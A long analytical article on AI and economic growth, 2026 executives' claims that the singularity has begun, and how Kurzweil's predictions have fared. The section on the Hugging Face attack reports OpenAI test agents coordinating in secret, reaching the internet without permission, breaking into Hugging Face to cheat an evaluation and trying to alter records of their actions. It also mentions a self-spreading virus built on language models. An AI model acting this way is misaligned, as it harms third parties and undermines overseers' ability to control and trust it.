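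Whether total spending on computation rises or falls as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the price increases use by 41 per cent, so total spending falls by 29 per cent. If it is 1.5, use increases by 183 per cent and spending rises by 41 per cent.

| Elasticity of demand | Spending after the price halves | Spending after ten halvings |
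|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down 29% | One thirty-second of the original |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 41% | 32 times the original |

If computing starts at 1 per cent of the economy and spending on everything else stays the same, ten halvings of its price cut its share to 0.03 per cent in the first case and raise it to 24 per cent in the last. The share stays constant only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". In 2005, he thought the true value was a little above 1. He suggested it might stay there because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each further improvement takes many times more computation than the last, so people keep buying more computing as it gets cheaper without transforming the results.

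The argument depends on the elasticity staying the same while prices fall a thousandfold, which probably wouldn't happen. People might buy far more computing while it keeps opening up new uses, then lose interest when those run out. Even if computing made up a large share of spending, growth might not be fast, because companies can waste money on it. The elasticity is still useful because economists can estimate it as prices change, years before an explosion would appear in national statistics.

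Quiggin republished the review on 19 October 2026. In the new preface to *The Singularity has been postponed*, he said he had already sketched the analysis relevant to the current debate about AI and growth. In November, he posted it again as *The singularity and the knife-edge* and applied the question to tokens, the units in which companies sell AI. He thought it looked "a bit more plausible" that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and have little effect on others. In that case, he expected most of the money spent on data centres to be lost.

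### What happened when tokens got cheaper

In the first half of 2026, the evidence seemed to point to a high elasticity. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. The spending figure came from an index compiled by the firm Silicon Data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026), Silicon Data describes the index as a proxy for what buyers are willing to pay at the margin, so it is a poor measure of total spending.

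OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by its head of insights, Peter Walker, reports that the average price of a million tokens there fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, while weekly use rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Spending must therefore have grown about 60-fold, which would imply an elasticity of 3.4 if the lower price were the only reason use rose.

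Other factors certainly contributed. Models improved and more customers found OpenRouter, both of which would have increased spending at any price. The average price also falls when buyers switch to cheaper models. By September, models with freely available weights accounted for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26 per cent of spending.

A temporary sale avoids some of these problems because little else changes in a few weeks. OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. But most of the share they gained came from other companies' models, so the sale showed that buyers readily switch suppliers, but not that they want much more AI in total when it gets cheaper.

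The response to lower prices then weakened. UDN's *No wonder Anthropic fell below its offering price this week* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on MarketWatch's coverage, says OpenRouter's own elasticity figure fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. Data from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, are similar. In Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Ramp's economists report that their customers' spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July, then by 1.5 per cent across August and September. Spending in October was 1.65 per cent higher than in September, although the average price had dropped by 21 per cent. If that drop happened within the month, the implied elasticity is about 1.07.

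The values are just above 1, as Quiggin's steady-growth case requires, and are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already taking over a rapidly growing share of the economy. But a few months of data from two companies cannot settle the matter, and Ramp's co-chief executive suggested that spending may have reached only a "local maximum".

### How quickly companies change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why demand might grow slowly even if the models keep improving. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Each takes time, and adoption often takes longest because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until decades later, when they had rearranged their factories around the motors.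 Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can kill people or lead to lawsuits.

One reply is that software spreads faster than electric motors did. Nobody had to build a factory to use ChatGPT, and its rapid growth shows how quickly people will try AI, but trying a chatbot does not reorganise a business. A better reply is that AI might eventually do the reorganising. A system that could do the work of managers and engineers might redesign a business around itself, which an electric motor could not do. New companies could also design themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. These arguments assume systems much more capable and independent than the ones businesses were using in 2026.

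Ramp's economists looked for such independence in their data on weekend AI use, reasoning that agents working on their own would continue when employees stop. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

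However, Walker reports that agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter in February 2026. Both findings can be true, because an agent that an employee starts on a weekday may use thousands of tokens for each one the employee types and finish the same day. The weekend share could also fall while independent work grew, if office use grew faster. Ramp's data are therefore good evidence that companies do not largely run themselves, but they do not show that agents are unimportant.

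In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, up from 16.6 per cent a year earlier. The share paying OpenAI was unchanged at 40.6 per cent. Companies can adopt a new supplier within a year, much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But a subscription is weak evidence of how much of a company's work AI does, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of all businesses.

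### Growth, profits and forecasts

US output showed no sign of explosive growth up to 2024. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that annual growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only twice between 2002 and 2024, in 2004 at the start of a housing bubble and in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic.

The companies selling AI were still losing money in late 2026. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million. The Los Angeles Times cites an Allianz Research estimate that the gap between growth in AI investment and growth in sales is nearly 46 per cent, wider than the 32 per cent measured during the telecoms bust of 2001. In the explosive-growth models, output has to pay for the next round of machines, but so far investors have been paying for much of it. The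 losses are weaker evidence of whether AI makes its users more productive, since customers benefit when suppliers sell at a loss.

Official forecasters expect little change. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth of under 2 per cent a year for the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, describes three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, which is half the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

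Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 per cent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they accept that AI's abilities are already exploding. They think double-digit growth would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and speed up research. People would also have to keep spending on the goods AI produced rather than on scarce land or human company, customers would need enough income to buy the output, and cyberattacks would have to do little damage. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet is cautious, because they would win even if growth reached 14 per cent, which is within the range Amodei suggested.

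Gross domestic product (GDP) could also miss much of what changes. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that GDP is useful for comparing rich and poor countries but is a weak guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better to live in. He thinks people should often hope for the one in which GDP grows more slowly.

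## Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and xAI said the singularity had begun, and the head of Google DeepMind said it was close. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by "singularity", which most of them did not explain. Neither the economic data nor the tests of AI research show runaway acceleration so far.

### What the executives said

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He gave no threshold for when a singularity begins. He described gradual progress in which each new wonder soon becomes routine, along a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. AI was already helping with AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he admitted that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own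 code without help.

Altman's essay combines three ideas that do not fit together well: Vinge's horizon, beyond which the future cannot be predicted; Good's runaway self-improvement; and Kurzweil's smooth exponential curve. Altman went on to forecast AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, but someone who had passed Vinge's horizon would have no basis for such forecasts. Zeff's TechCrunch article *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* (2025) called the essay typical of Altman, who promotes AGI while playing down its arrival. Fortune (2025) suggested that new research might prove him right.

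Altman went further on the podcast Relentless in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places the remark in the week after news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Altman expected the singularity to be hugely positive, but again did not define it.

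Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, had been making the same claim since January. He gave the clearest definition of any of the executives, describing the singularity on another podcast as a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence (LaPresse, 2026).

At the end of the month Musk sounded more cautious. He called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026). People may have written some of its strangest posts. By the summer, Musk was again saying without qualification that the singularity was here. According to Axios, he added that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That falls short of his own definition, and computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for many decades and at chess since the 1990s.

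Demis Hassabis ended the main presentation at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". But Bonifield's *Demis Hassabis said this might be the 'foothills of the singularity.' What?* (2026) reports that he also described it as another term for the arrival of full AGI. By the first definition the singularity has necessarily begun, but by the second it has not, because he thought AGI could still be four years away, though perhaps less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At Stanford that June, he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford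 Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity". Axios reports that he prefers "the AI exponential", which, taken literally, implies no break in history. Anthropic likewise treats full recursive self-improvement as a future possibility.

On 6 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's chief executive said that the singularity was already here, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). In it, he recalled a night in 2023 when early results with reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. In a later passage, included in the OpenAI forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he said that internal results gave him a strong expectation that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems increasingly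 driving their own development over the next few years.

Statements from November 2026 are also predictions. Geoffrey Hinton told European leaders in Dublin that machines will very soon surpass human intelligence, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a new update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The update's title gives 2027 as the year of the intelligence explosion.

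| Speaker | Has it begun? | Definition given | Nearest of the three meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | None | Accelerating change |
| Musk | Yes | A point of no return where AI surpasses human intelligence | The horizon |
| Hassabis | Depends on the definition | The present era, or the arrival of full AGI | Unclear |
| Amodei | Avoids the word | None | Accelerating change |
| Pachocki | Not yet | None, but he discusses recursive self-improvement | Intelligence explosion |

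### As accelerating change

Altman's claim is the hardest to refute in this sense, largely because it rules out little. He also said on the podcast, "This is the moment." But no point on a smooth exponential is special, so someone could have said the same thing in 1950 with equal justification.

Anyone who claims that the singularity began in a particular year needs to identify something that changed around then. Kurzweil's merger of people and AI, which he expects by 2045, would be such a change. Shortly after the podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He points out that nobody has merged with AI and that Musk's promised age of abundance has not arrived.

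Marcus also cites a Wall Street Journal report that large employers plan to hire more people, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. This is reasonable evidence that AI has not yet transformed the labour market. However, companies hire for many reasons, and runaway AI progress could begin inside AI laboratories while employment was still rising elsewhere.

### As a horizon

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, compared Altman's remark with Vinge's account of the singularity in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say the term has a precise meaning: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Marcus writes in his subtitle that nobody knows what the word means. He is closer to the truth, since Good's idea requires machines that repeatedly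 improve themselves and Vinge's does not. Vinge thought a superhuman mind might also come from improving the human brain.

Riemer and Peter object that saying AI "exceeds" human intelligence assumes both can be measured on a single scale. AI drafts contracts and writes code better than nearly everyone, yet it fails at things any child can do. This is a good objection to Musk's definition, which requires AI to surpass human intelligence as a whole. But a system could make the future unpredictable without being better than people at everything. Superhuman ability in scientific research would probably be enough, even if the system failed at simple tasks like tying shoelaces.

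#### What the Hugging Face attack showed

Much of the argument about control concerns the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI started the test, and that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. He adds that people can still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He is right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but that does not show that it was in control when the attack happened. His point about greed also weakens his case, because if competition keeps every company from stopping, being able to switch off any one system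 gives people little control over the pace of the technology.

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, proposed a different test in his interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez. He would expect AI in a singularity to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but they were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

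Jackson's test describes a machine rebellion, which none of the three meanings requires. A docile machine that designed better machines on request could still cause an intelligence explosion. Self-sufficiency is also not a sign of great intelligence. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus that sustains itself, though nobody would call it a singularity. It uses openly available language models to break into computers, then runs the models on the victims' chips to find more computers to attack.

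Nobody has shown that a superhuman mind exists or that one has caused good forecasters to start failing. The executives who say the singularity is here still make forecasts for particular years.

### As an intelligence explosion

Riemer and Peter mainly argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. Training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and using the model does not change them. The models that attacked Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the attack. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps to generate training data and write supporting code, but they stress that people start and direct every round of improvement.

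The models' fixed weights matter less than critics suggest, because Good's machine builds a successor instead of rewriting itself. A series of models could improve very quickly even if the weights of each one never changed after release. The critics' point about human direction is much stronger, and Axios agrees that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the data centres.

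Marcus uses Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He lists ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human should be able to do and says current systems can do at most two. The tasks come from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

Marcus is right that no existing system fits Good's definition. But he counts the successes himself, in a bet he hopes to win, and several of the tasks have little to do with AI research. A machine that wrote novels badly could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing AI.

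#### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-informed answer. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

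Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by software alone and conclude that it has not begun. In their view, the productivity gains from automating AI research have "not yet reached the threshold", although newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as their evidence, so their conclusion does not independently confirm that paper's result.

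They take the possibility seriously partly because a company could run so many AI systems as researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow that the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

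Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which would put Ord's r at about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

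This result depends on having enough computing power and data, which the calculation leaves out. Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for scarce experimental compute would remove the acceleration. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed. They also say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would limit the pace.

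The paper concedes in a note at the end that it is "tricky" to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to say when one has started. It calls on governments to require companies to report indicators such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Without such figures, outsiders could easily miss the start of an explosion, and it is hard for them to check an executive's claim that one is under way.

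### Is it marketing?

Marcus thinks that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and he agrees with an entrepreneur who dismissed the recent talk as public relations. The timing of the claims gives this view some support. Musk gave his definition as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Hassabis mentioned the foothills at the end of a two-hour product launch. Electrek (2026) notes that Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, and argues that he made new claims about AGI at Tesla because the company's sales and earnings were falling.

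Riemer and Peter suggest a motive other than raising money. They say that describing the Hugging Face attack as AI "going rogue" makes the technology sound impressive and draws attention away from OpenAI's poor security.

These are reasons to give the executives' word less weight, but they are not evidence that the claim is false. If Musk would be equally likely to announce a singularity whether or not one had begun, his announcement is not evidence either way. People have to look at measurements instead, and these count against a current explosion even if every executive is sincere.

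The marketing explanation also does not easily explain why some people in the industry ask for a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory safety rules. A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to let its chief scientist publish this.

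However, OpenAI might have some reason to publish Pachocki's appeal. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and an industry-wide slowdown could protect the companies already in the lead. OpenAI published his essay on the same weekend as its post about how much AI was speeding up its research. His appeal is therefore only moderate evidence of sincerity.

Warnings are better evidence when they come from people who give up money. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes how leading figures backed an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left the company before his equity vested. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe,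 supported Coxon and now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had no obvious financial benefit from changing his mind in public.

Such sacrifices show that people believe what they say, but sincere people can be wrong. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return that October.

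The people who sacrificed something also made a different claim from Altman and Musk. Coxon and Christiano warned about a loss of control that had not happened yet, and Pachocki wrote about the next few years. Their sincerity makes it more credible that people with inside knowledge expect drastic change soon, but it doesn't support the claim that the singularity has already begun.

### Is it a substitute religion?

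Some critics compare belief in the singularity to religious movements such as the Millerites. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires have adopted an ideology of technological salvation. He says it promises an escape from death and other human limits, reduces social problems to technical ones, and makes the endless growth of their companies look like a moral duty.

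In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace a group of overlapping movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are concerned with the far future or with improving human minds. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivate much of the race to build AGI, at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

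Some of the executives' language invites the comparison. Altman said he had been waiting for the singularity his whole life, and in his essay he imagines some people choosing to "plug in" to computers. Musk promises extraordinary abundance.

If these critics are right that the claims are sincere, the charge of cynical marketing needs some revision. But someone can be both sincere and well paid, and Becker argues partly that the belief is convenient for those who hold it.

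The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. A forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth resembles a prophecy of the end of the world, but astronomers can check it. The comparison with religion is more damaging when believers treat every outcome as confirmation. Altman's version comes close to this. He expects the singularity to feel manageable, so ordinary life is no evidence against it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new AI ability could count as another sign that it has arrived.

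The argument by Chan and colleagues is easier to test. Low returns to research or a severe shortage of experimental compute would count against it, and they specify the data companies would have to release to show whether either is the case. Gebru and Torres could fairly point out that one co-author, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, is a leading defender of longtermism, but readers can check an estimate of the returns to research without sharing her views about the far future.

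## How Kurzweil's predictions have fared

Kurzweil has published dated predictions for more than thirty years, and many of the dates have passed. He counts 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly correct. Other people's scores range from 7 to 42 per cent, though not always for the same predictions. The scorers disagree less about what happened than about what Kurzweil's words meant, how late a prediction could come true and still count as correct, and what to treat as a single prediction.

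### His own score

Most of the predictions come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book that describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 for that year, and that 102 of them, or 94 per cent, were entirely or essentially correct. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two.

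Kurzweil accused his critics of picking out a few failures and ignoring everything else. The complaint is fair, because seven failures reveal little about a list of more than a hundred predictions. But a forecaster who grades his own work, as Kurzweil did, has many borderline cases to decide and may decide most of them in his own favour. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight also graded his own forecasts, and found 88 per cent of them correct or essentially correct.

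The science journalist John Rennie attacked the January figure in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), before he saw the longer report. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were not very original and that most of the other predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to disprove. In 1990, for example, Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and information services over international networks. Rennie pointed out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction was correct, but a percentage score doesn't account for how safe it was.

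### How wording changes the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as correct. His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The prediction was wrong if "embedded" means built into the garment or jewelry, because only a few such products existed in 2009 and they were not common. If a computer in a pocket counts, the prediction was already close to true when he made it, since smartphones and electronic organisers had been on sale since the mid-1990s.

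The word "commonly" is also open to interpretation. Kurzweil wrote that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He marked this correct because manufacturers were already stacking layers in most image sensors and some other devices. Rennie called such chips a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey which projected that even in 2015 they would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil seems to call a technology common once people can buy it, while most readers would expect to find it in an ordinary computer. Rennie agreed that the chips would spread within a few years, so he would probably have accepted the same prediction with a later date.

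Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. In late 2010, the fastest machine in the world had about an eighth of that speed. Kurzweil marked the prediction as essentially correct because IBM was building a computer that would reach the target in 2012. He was roughly right about the trend, and his main error was the date, since an eightfold shortfall is equivalent to a three-year delay if speeds double every year.

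Kurzweil argued that a few years should not matter because the book's predictions were for decades, not single years. Yet the same report says he began studying these trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor who relied on his dates could have launched a product years too early.

Kurzweil was also generous with the label "partially correct". He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In 2010 he acknowledged that they did not, but gave himself partial credit because good dictation apps had just reached mobile phones.

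### What other people found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, tried to avoid both the self-marking and the selective choice of examples. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated the statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. The corresponding figures for a separate group of volunteers were 30 per cent and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

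How Armstrong divided the text also affected the result. He counted "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half credit for a passage whose only bold claim was wrong.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He told the assessors to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved many lessons and meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings. About 12 per cent of the ratings were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 10 per cent "undecidable" and 15 per cent "weakly false". The rest, just over half, were "false". The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false.

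The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed several well-known futurists' records in 2022, points out that these percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". He calls the original percentages meaningless, partly because volunteers could skip statements. That is too strong for the 2019 study, in which 24 of the 34 assessors rated every statement and leaving out the four who had skipped around made almost no difference. Its percentages are a reasonable summary of what a typical assessor thought. Luu's criticism applies more strongly to the 2009 study, in which only two people rated more than half of the predictions.

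Luu scored 59 of Kurzweil's predictions and judged 4 of them correct, or 7 per cent. He took them from a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited when repeating the 86 per cent claim. The predictions came from more than one book and had dates between 1985 and 2019. Luu read them literally, so a prediction that joined two claims with "and" failed if either claim was false. He also thought the correct ones were mostly safe bets, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, which did not depend on accelerating returns.

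| Scorer | Predictions | Counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% of ratings |
| Separate volunteer group | The same book's, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% of ratings |
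| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% of ratings |
| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

Luu grades the predictions literally, which can hide Kurzweil's foresight. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this as false because only neural nets were. Few people in 1999 would have expected neural nets to be widely used by then, so this was arguably one of the best technical predictions in the book.

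Armstrong's studies are the best guide to Kurzweil's overall accuracy, because they cover whole sets of predictions and the assessors had no reputation to protect. However, the volunteers came largely from one online community, and Armstrong told them not to consider whether a prediction was obvious. On these figures, somewhat less than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right, as were about a quarter of those for 2019.

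### Software, bodies and very small machines

Neither Armstrong nor Luu scores each field separately, but the individual verdicts suggest that Kurzweil was better at predicting software. A reader commenting on Armstrong's first study noted that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use shortly before 2020. The methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect this. But the technologies often arrived later than Kurzweil predicted. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, and Luu judges that phone translation was close to hopeless in 2010.

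Virtual reality was probably his worst field. In 2005, he told an audience that by 2010 computers would write images directly onto people's retinas and immerse them in virtual worlds. He also predicted that in 2019 simulated touch would be so convincing that people would prefer virtual sex to real sex. Armstrong singled out these predictions as a major reason for the low score.

Kurzweil's predicted dates for nanotechnology kept moving later. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computing by 2019, but chips were still made of silicon. In his 2010 report, he expected full-scale molecular engineering in the mid-to-late 2020s. By 2024, he had moved mature nanotechnology to the 2030s.

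Kurzweil based his prediction about life expectancy on a figure that was too high. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. A person's expected remaining life would then grow as they aged. Luu puts the actual increase at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue indefinitely. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved his date for gains of more than a year annually to 2029.

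Software probably did better because it can reach millions of people through devices they already own, whereas a headset has to be comfortable and a treatment has to pass clinical trials. People also may not want a technology that works, and forecasters cannot predict this from a graph of computing power. For example, most office meetings could have taken place online years before 2020, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic stopped them.

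### A baseline from 1967

A score of 42 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how other long-range forecasters have done. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

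*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel gave high marks to the forecasts of "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated. The experts tended to agree about clearly worded forecasts but were divided on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

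Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, made about ten years ahead, were rated about as accurate as Kahn and Wiener's, which were made 33 years ahead. His predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead, were rated much less accurate than theirs. The comparison is rough because Albright averaged the ratings for each forecast while Armstrong pooled all the ratings, and nobody measured how difficult either set of forecasts was. The comparison doesn't suggest that the law of accelerating returns made Kurzweil more accurate than earlier futurists.

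Kurzweil was overconfident, as were Kahn and Wiener. He rated his own predictions about twice as accurate as Armstrong's volunteers did. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent of their forecasts to come true, but about half that many did.

### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known predictions are still unresolved. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. He means the accelerating-change version of the singularity, in which people merge with their machines.

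Kurzweil's misses so far could fit either a fixed delay or one that grows with the length of the forecast. Some readers of Armstrong's studies suggested that the 2009 Kurzweil predicted looked much like the real 2019. If his predictions are always ten years early, those for 2019 should come true in 2029, but if everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true in 2039. For the 2029 date, which he was defending in 2002, a ten-year delay would mean 2039, and doubling the wait from 2002 would mean 2056. Neither rule is reliable, because some predictions came true on time and others may never come true.

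In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to convince judges in a text conversation that it is human. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

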